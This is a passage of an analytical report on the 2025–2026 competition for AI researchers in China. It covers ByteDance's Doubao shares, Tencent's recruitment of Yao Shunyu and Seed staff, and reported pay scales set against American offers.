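The shares also give people a reason to stay. A rival has to make up for the unvested shares a researcher would lose by leaving, and those shares are worth more each time ByteDance raises their price. Someone with 10,000 unvested Doubao shares would have lost $100,000 by leaving in October 2025 and $170,200 by leaving at the end of August 2026, without any new grant. A cash bonus of the same size would give a researcher a reason to stay only until ByteDance had paid it.

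However, ByteDance controls nearly everything that affects the value of these shares. It decides the price, when to buy shares back and how many each person may sell. 氪研社 compares it to a casino that both sets up the table and acts as the bank. Employees with ordinary ByteDance options can at least compare the price with the November sale by investors and some private trades, but nobody outside the company trades Doubao shares. None of the reports on the price gives the total number of shares, so employees and outsiders cannot use them to work out how much the AI business is worth at $17.02 a share.

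That business may also be far from making a profit. According to a LatePost report cited by 字母榜, more than 200 million people used the Doubao app each day in the first half of 2026, but the app earned less than 1 million yuan (about $148,000) a day. LatePost estimated that it cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run. ByteDance also sells access to its models through its cloud service, and the Financial Times linked the rising share price to faster sales there and to better models. The share price may be reasonable, but it depends heavily on profits ByteDance hopes to make later.

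Employees who swap cash for Doubao shares also concentrate their risk. If the AI business did badly, their shares could lose value just as their jobs became less secure. Those who take the cash can spend it or invest it in something unrelated to ByteDance. The swap makes most sense for people who already have enough cash and know something encouraging about Doubao's prospects. Seed's researchers are better placed than most to judge its models.

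According to Benzinga's summary, the plan started a debate about whether it would divide the staff, discourage teamwork and make people less willing to change teams. An engineer who builds video recommendations for Douyin might help the company as much as a colleague at Seed, yet receive no Doubao shares. A Seed researcher might hesitate to move to another department, even if ByteDance needed them more there.

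字母榜 saw the introduction of Doubao shares as a possible first step towards listing the AI business separately, which could give the shares a market price. Another Chinese video company, Kuaishou, said in May that it was considering reorganising its AI video business, Kling, and might bring in outside investors. Doubao would be harder to separate, because Seed's models also run in Douyin and in ByteDance's video editor and cloud service. An independent Doubao would have to agree prices with ByteDance for models, computing power and access to users. Even after a listing, staff would benefit only if ByteDance chose to exchange their virtual shares for real ones.

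## Whom has Tencent hired, and what did it offer?

Tencent's most senior AI recruit is Yao Shunyu, who joined from OpenAI in September 2025 and now runs its work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. Tencent has also hired at least three senior people, and probably almost 30 people in total, from ByteDance's Seed team. Several of their new roles are public, but their pay is not, and the reports of doubled salaries all come from one article.

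### The offers of double pay

That article is The Information's report of 11 December 2025. Seeking Alpha's *Tencent said to have poached ByteDance's researchers to beef up AI talent* summarises it in more detail than Ben's Bites did. According to this summary, Tencent had hired at least some of the ByteDance researchers it wanted and was demoting less experienced leaders of its own AI team. Yahoo Finance's *China's tech giants offer lavish year-end bonuses amid AI talent war* also said that Tencent had lured "several researchers" by offering to double their salaries, but it credited The Information too, so it doesn't independently confirm the report. Neither summary gives the researchers' old or new salaries, how many accepted, or how long Tencent promised to pay the higher rate.

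Tencent needed outsiders partly because of how it had organised its AI work. According to Seeking Alpha, it had spread the Hunyuan team across many departments, which competed, wasted resources and lacked a research focus. If two departments had 1,000 chips each and trained similar models, Tencent would pay twice for much the same work, and neither department could train a model that needed 2,000 chips. A well-paid newcomer to either department would face the same limit, which helps explain why Tencent hired and reorganised at the same time.

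A headhunter who goes by Allen described even higher offers in Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) ("The great migration of AI talent at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba"). He recalled that a large company trying to strengthen its language model team quickly at the end of 2025 generally offered triple pay to important staff at the leading model developers. The timing and purpose fit Tencent, but the article does not name the company, and other large Chinese companies were also hiring.

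Tencent has confirmed the recruitment drive but not the pay it offered. In January 2026 its chief executive, Pony Ma, told staff that Hunyuan had changed its hiring and organisation and attracted more "native AI talent" (Sun, 2026, *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan*). In March, Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) listed "recruiting top-tier AI talent" among the investments funded by its main businesses. The announcement's review of the year mentions neither ByteDance nor doubled salaries.

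### Yao Shunyu

Yao was 28 when Tencent made him chief AI scientist. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI as a researcher in June 2024, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's article. The digest has the wrong dates for some later events, including 2024 for his appointment at Tencent.

His research is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In ReAct, a method from 2022, a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as running a search, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, lets a model try several lines of reasoning and abandon the weak ones. Yao also worked on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. At OpenAI he helped launch Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches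 the web and writes reports.

Tencent's recruit, Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), also uses the English name Vinces. A different Yao Shunyu, a physicist whose name ends in another Chinese character (姚顺宇), worked at Anthropic.

Reports of his pay appeared in September 2025, three months before Tencent announced his title. According to The Daily Star's *Tencent hires top OpenAI researcher* (2025), people who spoke to Bloomberg said his package could reach 100 million yuan (about $14.8 million). Tencent then posted a screenshot on its WeChat account of a headline about his appointment, stamped "rumour", but did not say what was wrong with it. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* instead reports that Chinese media speculated about *more* than 100 million yuan and that Tencent dismissed that figure.

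Tencent itself announced the hire in December, so the stamp must have referred to some other detail, such as the pay, or have been misleading. If Tencent meant the pay, the true sum could be lower, higher or spread over several years. A package of 100 million yuan over four years would be 25 million a year (about $3.7 million), while the same sum paid every year would match the average reported for Guo Daya at ByteDance. Neither Yao nor Tencent answered Bloomberg's questions, so the 100 million is best treated as an unconfirmed upper estimate.

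### The new organisation

The December 2025 reorganisation created the AI infrastructure department that Yao took over, as well as units for AI data and for a data computing platform, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push*. Pandaily does not list Yao's other department, for large language models, among the new units, which supports IMD's account that it had existed since May.

Yao's direct line to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, probably matters most when he needs something from outside his engineering group. According to Caixin's digest, Yao wants Tencent's models to make good use of a person's context, such as their chat history, and considers this more important than high scores on standard tests. To do that in WeChat, he needs the cooperation of the people who run it.

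At first, image and video models remained in a separate department under Bo Liefeng, who had joined the Hunyuan team in July 2025. On 24 July 2026 Tencent merged the two model departments into one under Yao, according to *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* (Wu and Li, 2026). Zhong Zhao, who led work on generating images and video from text, left the company. Wu and Li's source expected Bo's role to change too, and Tech星球 reported that by November he was leaving.

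### The hires of 2026

| Person | Came from | Reported role at Tencent | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang Tianyu | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Principal scientist; technical lead for reinforcement learning on multimodal models | Announced January 2026; left in November |
| Xiao Xuefeng | Seed, where he led the visual AI platform team | Hunyuan; title not reported | Probably by March 2026 |
| Zhang Chi | Seed, as an infrastructure expert | Hunyuan; title not reported | Probably by March 2026 |
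| Feng Jiashi | Seed, as head of basic research on vision | Head of the multimodal team at Tencent's AGI research centre | By November 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Leads work on vision-language models | July 2026 |

Multimodal models handle images, video or sound as well as text. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

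Pang announced his move on 29 January on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, in a post that also advertised jobs in the team. His titles come from his profile there, since Tencent had made no official announcement. Sun said both that he had recently joined and that he was about to join. The second is more likely, because Tech星球 reported that he left in November after less than nine months.

The evidence for the ByteDance group is less direct. Tech星球, relaying an earlier Jiemian report, wrote that nearly 30 members of Seed had joined "a certain large company in China" within a year, to work on AI infrastructure and data. The company is very probably Tencent, because the article's examples, Xiao, Zhang and Feng, all went there, and it separately mentions a small number of Seed staff who went to Alibaba. The article doesn't name the rest of the group, so the count is hard to check.

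TechNode supported part of this account in an earlier report, from March 2026. Summarising an article from the Chinese technology site 36Kr, it wrote that Tencent had hired senior Seed staff who worked on visual AI platforms, infrastructure engineering, training infrastructure and reinforcement learning algorithms. The first two areas match Xiao's and Zhang's old jobs, so both had probably moved by then. The hiring came just before Tencent planned to launch its next model, Hunyuan 3.0, in the second quarter.

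Tian was Tencent's second recruit from OpenAI, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencents LLM team*. He had worked with Yao at OpenAI, and both had studied at Tsinghua. Wu and Li's source thought Tian might become the real head of multimodal work under Yao. Feng's later title suggests that Tencent divided this work between at least two recruits, though it is unclear how the two teams fit together.

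Wu and Li also mention a senior researcher who left Kling, Kuaishou's AI video business, and returned to Tencent to work on games, not Hunyuan.

### Why Tencent wanted people who build training systems

Several of the Seed recruits worked on training infrastructure, the software and machinery that let thousands of chips train one model together. The software divides the model and its training data among the chips, passes results between them and saves progress so that a broken chip doesn't lose weeks of work. Researchers can't test an idea for a better model at full size until this system works.

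Reinforcement learning makes the engineering harder, because each round has several steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a set of problems.
2. Another program scores the answers, for instance by running the code the model has written.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The chips that write answers receive the new version of the model, and the next round begins.

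A model writes its answers a small piece at a time, but it can process a finished answer all at once when learning from it. The best way to divide the model among the chips is therefore different for writing answers and for adjusting the model, so the system has to rearrange the model in every round. Some answers also take much longer than others. If most chips finish after one minute and a few need five, those that finish early may stand idle for four minutes.

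ByteDance's veRL (Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning) is software for running this cycle. A researcher describes the steps of a training method in a fairly short program, and veRL assigns the work to the chips and rearranges the model between the writing and learning stages. The researcher can change the method without rebuilding the underlying system.

Suppose a round takes ten minutes on 1,000 chips, and six of those minutes go to writing answers. If engineers cut the writing time to four minutes, the round takes eight minutes and the company can run 25% more rounds in a day. To get the same gain from hardware, it would need about 250 more chips, even if the system used them perfectly.

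Such savings were especially useful to Tencent in late 2025. Its capital spending fell by 24% in the third quarter, to 13 billion yuan, and managers blamed the supply of AI chips rather than a change of strategy, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Lau said Tencent had enough advanced chips for the training it was doing. But a company that can't easily buy more chips has a strong reason to hire people who can use its existing ones more efficiently.

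ByteDance has published veRL as open-source software, so Tencent could get the code without hiring anyone. It needed people who had run such systems on a very large number of chips and knew what tends to fail and how to adapt the software to different hardware. Tech星球 likewise concluded that the Seed recruits filled gaps in Tencent's engineering for training and for visual models.

### What Tencent offered besides money

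Tencent's pitch to researchers included research freedom and the chance to influence a team during its reorganisation, according to Seeking Alpha. Researchers who joined ByteDance could work on China's most popular AI app, but their team's leaders would already be in place. Tencent had senior jobs open or was willing to demote the people who held them.

The clearest example of the authority Tencent gave its hires is Yao, a former OpenAI researcher who was running two departments within about three months of joining. Pang got a senior title and the technical lead of a team, Feng got his own team, and Tian reports directly to Yao. For someone with strong views on how to build a model, this kind of authority may be worth more than a further rise in salary.

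Tencent could also offer more computing power as 2026 went on. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) put capital spending for the three months to June at 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.8 billion), nearly three times as much as a year earlier. That was two-thirds of what it spent in the whole of 2025. Capital spending includes offices and land as well as data centres, but Tencent said it had "substantially stepped up" its purchases of computing power. The reports on Yao, Pang and Tian do not mention any promise of chips, so computing power was probably a general attraction rather than a term of their contracts.

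These benefits can disappear faster than a salary. Pang's department lost its separate status in a merger about six months after he announced his move, and he left four months later. No reason for his departure is public, and it may be unrelated to the merger. But anyone who joins for a particular role risks losing it in a reorganisation, and Tencent restructured its model teams three times between May 2025 and July 2026.

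### The Qingyun programme

Tencent also recruits people at the start of their careers through its Qingyun programme, which is for outstanding technology students from around the world. Peng Haibin (2026) reports in Yicai's *一批北大和清华博士，从字节和腾讯拿到数百万年薪* ("PhDs from Peking and Tsinghua universities get millions of yuan a year from ByteDance and Tencent") that Tencent promises graduates in the programme individual training, work on advanced research topics, jobs in its main businesses and "extremely competitive pay".

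A pay scale that circulated online lists 1 million to 3 million yuan or more (about $148,000 to $445,000), with no upper limit, but Tencent has not confirmed it. People familiar with Peking University's doctoral graduates told Peng that first-year packages of several million yuan are no longer rare in AI, which is consistent with the scale. Such packages usually include shares or options, so a graduate on 3 million yuan might receive much less than that in cash.

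The programme competes directly with ByteDance's Top Seed, which planned to hire about 30 doctoral graduates for the class of 2026. Tencent would have to compensate an experienced Seed researcher for giving up unvested ByteDance options, but a graduate has none. But many Peking University students intern at ByteDance before they graduate. ByteDance's Beijing headquarters is less than 10 km from the campus, while Tencent's is in Shenzhen.

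### Tencent's published staff costs

Unlike ByteDance, Tencent publishes its accounts. Its results for 2025 give the following costs, in billions of yuan:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff costs | 112.8 | 130.7 | 16% |
| Share-based pay, included in staff costs | 23.4 | 31.9 | 36% |
| Research and development | 70.7 | 85.7 | 21% |
| Staff costs within research and development | 56.1 | 63.6 | 13% |

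Almost half of the 36% rise in share-based pay came from a single charge of 4.0 billion yuan, so the rise is weaker evidence of a hiring war than it appears. Tencent recorded the charge when it restructured a commercial arrangement at an overseas subsidiary. Without it, share-based pay would have grown by about 19% and total staff costs by about 12%.

A higher share price can also raise the cost of share awards without extra hiring. Tencent granted 43.9 million shares to staff and directors in 2025, 30% fewer than the year before. But the average exercise price of its new options, which roughly follows the share price, rose from HK$298 to HK$532. At those prices, the 2025 share grants were worth about 25% more than the previous year's.

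Staff costs accounted for only half of the 15.1 billion yuan increase in research spending. Other research spending grew by about 51%, and Tencent named depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment it already owns, as one of the causes.

Some of the growth in staff costs comes from a larger workforce. Tencent had 115,076 employees at the end of September 2025, nearly 6% more than a year earlier, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*. Total pay for the quarter rose from 29.6 billion yuan to 32.4 billion, but pay per employee rose only 3.5%, to about 282,000 yuan.

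Such a small average increase could still include very large raises for a few people. If Tencent hired 100 researchers who earned 2 million yuan a year and doubled their pay, the raises would add 200 million yuan a year, or 0.15% of its staff costs in 2025. An outsider could not detect this in the accounts, because the staff-cost total also covers people who work on games, payments, advertising and cloud services. Tencent does not publish how many people work on Hunyuan or what they earn. It also spreads the cost of share awards over the years in which they vest, so shares it promised a recruit in December 2025 would barely affect that year's figures.

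The 2026 results have the same limits. Tencent (2026) reports general and administrative expenses, which include research, of 33.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, almost the same as a year earlier. But the 4.0 billion yuan charge very probably fell in the first quarter of 2025, and without it the increase would be about 14%. In the second quarter, these expenses rose 22% to 38.8 billion yuan, which Tencent attributed mainly to research on its Hunyuan models, AI in WeChat and AI features in other products. Awards settled in Tencent's own shares cost about 5.6 billion yuan, slightly less than a year earlier.

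The same document gives the closest figure for the cost of Tencent's AI push. Second-quarter operating profit, excluding share-based pay and some other items, was 75.6 billion yuan. It would have been 86.1 billion without Tencent's new AI products, including Hunyuan and Yuanbao. Those products therefore cost Tencent 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in three months, after subtracting what they earned. That figure covers computing power and marketing as well as salaries, but it excludes share-based pay, which may be the largest part of a senior researcher's package.

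## Who earns the high salaries, and who does not?

Most of what outsiders know about individual AI researchers' pay comes from recruiters and from staff who talk to journalists, because company accounts do not show it. They say a handful of people have packages above 100 million yuan a year, while an ordinary researcher on large models gets 2 million to 3 million. Most other workers in Chinese technology earn much less, and in 2025 the number of people looking for AI jobs grew faster than the number of openings.

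### Pay by rank

The most detailed account is 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* ("From interns on 5,000 yuan a day to packages above 100 million, the fight for AI talent goes wild"), which the AI channel of the technology site 36Kr published in September 2026. It divides AI staff into five groups:

| Who | How many | Reported pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after researchers | A few at each company | Above 100 million yuan a year | Above $14.8 million |
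| Well-known specialists | 10 to 20 at each large company | Above 10 million yuan a year | Above $1.5 million |
| The best new doctoral graduates | Some dozens at each company | 5 million yuan a year or more | $740,000 or more |
| Ordinary model researchers | The largest group of regular staff | 2 million to 3 million yuan a year | $300,000 to $450,000 |
| Doctoral interns in the most important areas | Not given | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | $740 to $890 a day |

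The yearly figures are total pay, including options and bonuses. A researcher at a large company told 智能涌现 that 2 million yuan had become the least an ordinary researcher would accept, up from 1 million a year earlier. People who change employers seem to gain most. One researcher born in 1998 went from 1 million yuan to 3 million by moving to a leading company, while former colleagues guessed that the increase was 50%.

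A new graduate on 5 million yuan earns about twice as much as the ordinary researchers who may be training them. This can happen when a company pays new hires the current market rate but raises existing staff's pay more slowly.

Suppose an AI team has 1,000 people, about the size of ByteDance's Seed according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* ("Behind 29-year-old Zeng Yan, what kind of AI army is ByteDance building?"). If 5 of them earn 100 million yuan a year, 15 earn 10 million, 40 new graduates earn 5 million and the other 940 earn 2.5 million, the team costs 3.2 billion yuan a year (about $475 million). The five best-paid people receive 16% of that, and the 940 ordinary researchers receive 73%. Raising the going rate for ordinary researchers would therefore cost the company far more than hiring one more star.

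Tech星球's article of November 2026 suggests that more people earn salaries at the upper levels. The headhunter Allen said that many core members of Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi team reach 10 million yuan in cash and options within three to five years of graduating. Allen also said a company would have to offer 20 million yuan (about $3 million) to hire one of DeepSeek's core staff, because another company would. "Many" is hard to reconcile with 10 to 20 people at each large company, unless Allen defines "core member" very narrowly.

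Zeng Yan, who helps lead work on ByteDance's video model Seedance, is one of the company's best-known young researchers, yet 雷峰网 estimated pay packages for posts at Zeng's reported rank at only several million yuan. This suggests that the lower count of high earners is closer to the truth, though the estimate is based on a leak and may leave out Doubao shares.

These accounts all depend on people with reasons to quote high figures. Headhunters usually earn a percentage of the pay they negotiate, and 智能涌现 describes candidates who use one company's offer to get more from the next. People also talk more about unusual offers than ordinary ones. The articles give roughly similar package sizes and draw on different recruiters, so the range of 2 million to 3 million is fairly credible. The number of people with packages above 100 million is much less certain.

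Averages for the wider market are lower. The China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* ("Too impatient to wait for graduation: 6 million yuan a year to grab talent", 2026) cites figures from the careers network Maimai. AI scientists and technical leaders averaged 132,800 yuan a month, and important jobs such as algorithm researcher generally paid more than 60,000 in early 2026. That is about 1.6 million and more than 720,000 yuan a year, before any bonus or options. Most of these jobs are probably outside the few teams that train the largest models.

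### Interns and new graduates

In July 2026 a student showed off an internship offer from DeepSeek at 5,500 yuan a day before tax, according to 虎嗅网's *实习生，月入12万* ("Interns earning 120,000 yuan a month", 2026). The student was in Tsinghua University's Yao Class, a computer science programme that admits a few dozen people a year. Over a month of 22 working days, that comes to 121,000 yuan, or about $18,000.

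智能涌现 wrote that two years earlier doctoral interns had averaged 10,000 yuan a month. The best rates now are 11 to 13 times that, but the comparison sets an average for all doctoral interns against the top of today's market. Zhou Tianming, a second-year doctoral student who works on video generation, gave 中国新闻周刊 a more typical history for a good student:

| When | Zhou's daily pay as an intern |
|---|---|
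| 2024, on self-driving cars | About 350 yuan |
| 2025, on joining a large-model team | 400 yuan |
| Later, in large-model work | 1,000 yuan |
| Second half of 2026, in a programme for young talent | 2,000 yuan |

Zhou's pay rose nearly sixfold but was still only about a third of the top rate. Zhou also said that five interns might cost a company as much as one regular employee. Five interns on 40,000 yuan a month cost 2.4 million yuan a year, which is within the reported range for an ordinary model researcher.

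Very few interns can be earning 5,000 yuan a day. Tencent planned to hire more than 10,000 interns for 2026 and ByteDance more than 7,000, according to Liu's *Tencent, ByteDance, Other Chinese Tech Giants Vie for AI Interns*. CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026) reported that Baidu was offering another 5,000 places. If each of the three companies paid the top rate to 100 interns, those 300 would be about 1.4% of the combined 22,000.

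Pay is best documented for new doctoral graduates, because a professor has discussed it under his own name. Liu Zhiyuan, who helps lead Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory, told 中国新闻周刊 that its doctoral graduates in large models can get more than 6 million yuan a year (about $890,000), and those with master's degrees more than 1 million. He may be inclined to mention the best offers, and the laboratory had only 14 graduates in 2026. Four joined ByteDance, three joined companies that grew out of the laboratory, one joined DeepSeek, and the others stayed in research.

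Pay in ByteDance's Top Seed programme rose from about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 to between 3 million and 5 million in 2025, and to more than 6 million for some core posts in 2026, according to LatePost. 虎嗅网 described this as doubling year after year, which is true of the rise from 2024 to 2025. The 2026 figure, however, applies only to some posts and is just 20% above the top of the 2025 range.

Graduates receive only part of this in cash. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 told 智能涌现 that a 6-million-yuan package included ByteDance options, Doubao shares and bonuses. If half of such a package were cash, the graduate would receive 3 million yuan and depend on ByteDance's buybacks for the rest.

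The packages in Peng's October report for Yicai fit these figures, and Peng adds that some people with master's degrees get thousands of yuan a day. The English version, Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, gives "millions of US dollars" as the equivalent of "several million Chinese yuan". But 3 million yuan is about $445,000, and $2 million is nearly 13.5 million yuan.

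### Guo Daya's 100 million yuan

On 16 April 2026, Bloomberg relayed to English readers LatePost's report that Guo Daya had left DeepSeek for ByteDance. According to Wang's account in Bloomberg, Guo's total compensation, including options, could average 100 million yuan a year. People online turned this into an annual salary of nearly 100 million yuan.

Li Liang, vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin, denied the salary story the same day, Yicai Global reported. He said that Guo had no special conditions and that everyone who joins Seed has the same pay structure. It consists of cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options, with the options vesting over four years.

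Li's denial does not contradict most of what LatePost reported. Two employees can have the same pay structure, such as a three-month bonus, and still earn very different amounts. Li also gave no figure for Guo's package. His forecast that some Seed staff might make several hundred million yuan in four years is consistent with LatePost's sum, since 400 million over four years averages 100 million a year.

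A hypothetical package shows how the headline figure could arise. Suppose a researcher gets 4 million yuan a year in cash, or 16 million over four years, plus options and Doubao shares worth 64 million yuan at today's prices, and keeps all the shares until the end of the fourth year.

| Share prices after four years | Value of the shares | Total with cash | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 32 million yuan | 48 million | 12 million |
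| Unchanged | 64 million | 80 million | 20 million |
| Twice today's | 128 million | 144 million | 36 million |
| Six times today's | 384 million | 400 million | 100 million |

Every row describes the same contract. A journalist whose source expects share prices to rise sixfold can truthfully report that the package "could reach an average of" 100 million yuan a year. If the next writer drops "could" and "average" and calls the sum a salary, readers will think the researcher gets more than 8 million yuan a month, when the monthly cash pay in this example is about 333,000.

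Prices would have to rise by about 57% a year to increase sixfold in four years. Doubao shares rose by 70% in about their first eleven months, while ByteDance's ordinary options rose by 20%. A forecast of 100 million yuan would therefore depend mostly on Doubao shares, and on many more years of similar growth.

The Chinese word *nianxin* (年薪) adds to the confusion because dictionaries translate it as "annual salary", but reporters and recruiters often use it for the whole pay package. For example, the doctoral candidate's 6 million yuan with options and Doubao shares was called a *nianxin*. An English headline that translates the word literally as "salary" may therefore mislead readers about the pay.

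LatePost's sources are unnamed, and ByteDance has a reason to play down the sum, since other Seed researchers might ask for the same. Guo most likely has a large package with an ordinary structure, which might be worth 100 million yuan a year if ByteDance's AI business grows very fast.

Tencent's Yao Shunyu is the other famous person linked to 100 million yuan, and that sum is also disputed. The clearest sign that a Chinese company would pay so much comes from robotics. Semafor reported in May 2026 that a Chinese robotics company had advertised a salary of $18 million, or about 121 million yuan, for a chief scientist. The advertisement does not show that anyone received that salary. The company is probably UBTech, because a headline that Wang cited links it to the same sum.

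### How American pay compares

In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered AI researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is up to $75 million a year, or about 506 million yuan, five times the sum in the story about Guo. Bloomberg reported a package of hundreds of millions of dollars over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta offer with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, but joined Meta a few months later. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Wired, which had also reported the $300 million figure, that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages. He also rejected The Wall Street Journal's description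 of Tulloch's offer.

The factor of five compares unlike things:

| | Meta, 2025 | Guo Daya, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Up to $300 million in total | About 100 million yuan ($14.8 million) a year |
| Period | Four years | Options vest over four years |
| Form of pay | Large cash bonuses and other pay that is easy to turn into cash, besides shares | Cash, ByteDance options and Doubao options |
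| Market price for the shares | Yes | No |
| Replacement of shares lost at the old employer | Included in some offers | Not reported |
| Company's response | Said that people had misrepresented the size and structure of its packages | Denied the sum as a salary |

Some of Meta's offers included payment for shares that researchers would lose by leaving their employers, so the raise was smaller than the offer. For example, a researcher who gave up $100 million of unvested OpenAI shares for a $300 million package would gain $200 million by moving. The headline figure for Guo's package depends on future share prices. If the package resembled the hypothetical one above, it would be worth 20 million yuan (about $3 million) a year at today's share prices, and the largest packages reported at Meta would be about 25 times as large.

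By the start of 2026, OpenAI had sped up the vesting of new employees' options and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million (10.1 million yuan), according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. At a large Chinese company, only about 10 to 20 people, plus the few at the very top, receive that much in total annual pay, by 智能涌现's count.

The gap is much smaller for beginners. 虎嗅网 wrote that four- to six-month internships abroad pay $7,000 to $18,000 a month, so the Yao Class student's offer from DeepSeek matched the top of that range. The best Chinese doctoral graduates start at $740,000 or more. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* gives a similar figure for top-level software engineers, whose packages passed $700,000 around 2023. American pay has very probably risen since. The Chinese figures are also newer than those for Meta, some by more than a year, and the going rate could double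 in a year.

### Raises for everyone else

Tencent's total pay per employee was about 282,000 yuan in the third quarter of 2025. Over a full year that would be 1.1 million, so an ordinary model researcher on 2 million to 3 million gets roughly two to three times the company average. Tencent pays well by Chinese standards. Shanghai's minimum wage, the highest in the country, is 2,740 yuan a month, Wallstreetcn reported. The best-paid AI interns earn twice that in a day.

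Other companies announced widely varying raises around the time of ByteDance's email. Wallstreetcn reported that JD.com's buyers and sales staff, who do not build AI models, were to receive an average of 25 monthly salaries for 2025. A ByteDance employee with an ordinary three-month bonus gets 15. Totals were lower in other JD.com departments, but 92% of staff received their full bonus or more.

Factory workers got far less. The battery maker CATL raised basic pay for employees at its six lowest levels by 150 yuan a month (1,800 yuan, or about $267, a year) from January 2026. It also offered a one-off reward of at least 3,200 yuan to people who worked through the Spring Festival. Social media posts said the carmaker BYD was raising pay for technical research staff by 500 to 3,000 yuan a month, and by as much as 4,500 for a few. BYD confirmed that it was raising pay but did not confirm the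 amounts.

Wallstreetcn connected all these raises with the government's plan to increase household incomes. Households receive about 40% of China's national output as income, it wrote, compared with about 60% worldwide, and the government wants people to spend more. Large pay packages for AI researchers can do little to help with that. An extra 1 million yuan for each of 1,000 researchers comes to 1 billion yuan. A raise of 150 yuan a month for a million factory workers comes to 1.8 billion yuan a year, and people on low wages usually spend more of any extra income. The policy may have encouraged broad raises such as CATL's, but it does not explain doubled offers to a few specialists well.

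Six of China's ten biggest technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, also dismissed between 4% and 10% of their employees after the pandemic, according to *Involution, No Revolution*, a study of intern labour. ByteDance was still cutting jobs in 2024, while Tencent's workforce was growing again by 2025.

Job cuts on that scale could pay for many specialists. If a company with 100,000 employees cut 4% of them, each costing 500,000 yuan a year, it would save 2 billion yuan a year, enough for 200 pay packages of 10 million yuan. But there is no evidence that ByteDance or Tencent dismissed people to fund specialists' pay, and ByteDance's December budget included raises for all employees.

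Even AI staff at large companies have fewer chances to move up. Allen told Tech星球 that there were fewer management posts and that promotion had become harder. During 2026 the companies concentrated on a few main projects and merged smaller AI teams, which eliminated many team leaders' jobs.

### More openings, and more applicants

Figures from the recruitment site Zhaopin seem at first to contradict the idea of a shortage. In the first three quarters of 2025, AI job openings in China rose by 3% from a year earlier while the number of candidates rose by 39%, Lv reported, so there were about 35% more candidates for each job. In the third quarter alone the difference was smaller, with openings up 11% and candidates up 23%. Caixin Global (2025) also reported in December that the supply of AI workers was growing faster than demand, although ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the five companies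 posting the most new AI jobs.

Reports from 2026 give the opposite impression. From January to May, Zhaopin counted 3.08 openings for every qualified AI candidate, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of a Rest of World article. Demand had certainly grown by then, but this ratio also leaves out unqualified applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 308 jobs and only 100 of them meet the requirements. There are then 3.08 openings for each qualified candidate, but more than three applicants for each opening. Employers can't fill all the jobs, even though at least 692 applicants won't get one.

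Estimates of the growth in openings also differ widely:

| Period in 2026 | What the source counted | Increase on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | AI openings, cited by CnTechPost | About 12-fold |
| Spring | New AI postings on Maimai, cited by 中国新闻周刊 | "8.7 times" |
| Three weeks after the Spring Festival | Postings on Zhaopin for work on AI agents | 455% |

The agent figure appears in the Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026), which linked the surge to the February release of the agent software OpenClaw and described a short-term shortage. All of these numbers are hard to reconcile with growth of 11% in the third quarter of 2025, so although demand clearly rose, it is unclear by how much. The platforms probably define AI jobs differently, and an employer can create an "AI opening" by adding the term to an existing job.

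Maimai found only 0.26 candidates for each high-performance computing job, or about four jobs for every engineer. These engineers work on the computing systems that AI models run on, and Tencent's recruits from Seed included specialists in this work.

Employers have become choosier, so average applicants can have weak prospects even while top candidates earn high pay. Allen told Tech星球 that a candidate who scored 60 or 70 out of 100 could get an offer when the market was hottest, but companies now pay only for those who score 80 or 90. Allen described an ideal candidate as someone who went straight from a famous university to a leading AI team, has three to five years' experience and has worked on a project from beginning to end.

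### Elite universities and the rest

Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University formerly in ByteDance's Top Seed programme, expects the pay gap between graduates of leading universities and others to widen. Yang told Peng that even universities ranked in China's top 15 or 20 might soon have no place in advanced AI, because Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could do what their graduates do. The founder of an AI startup, speaking under a pseudonym, warned of a downward spiral in which ordinary universities lack research money because they have no ties to companies, and their students then learn less.

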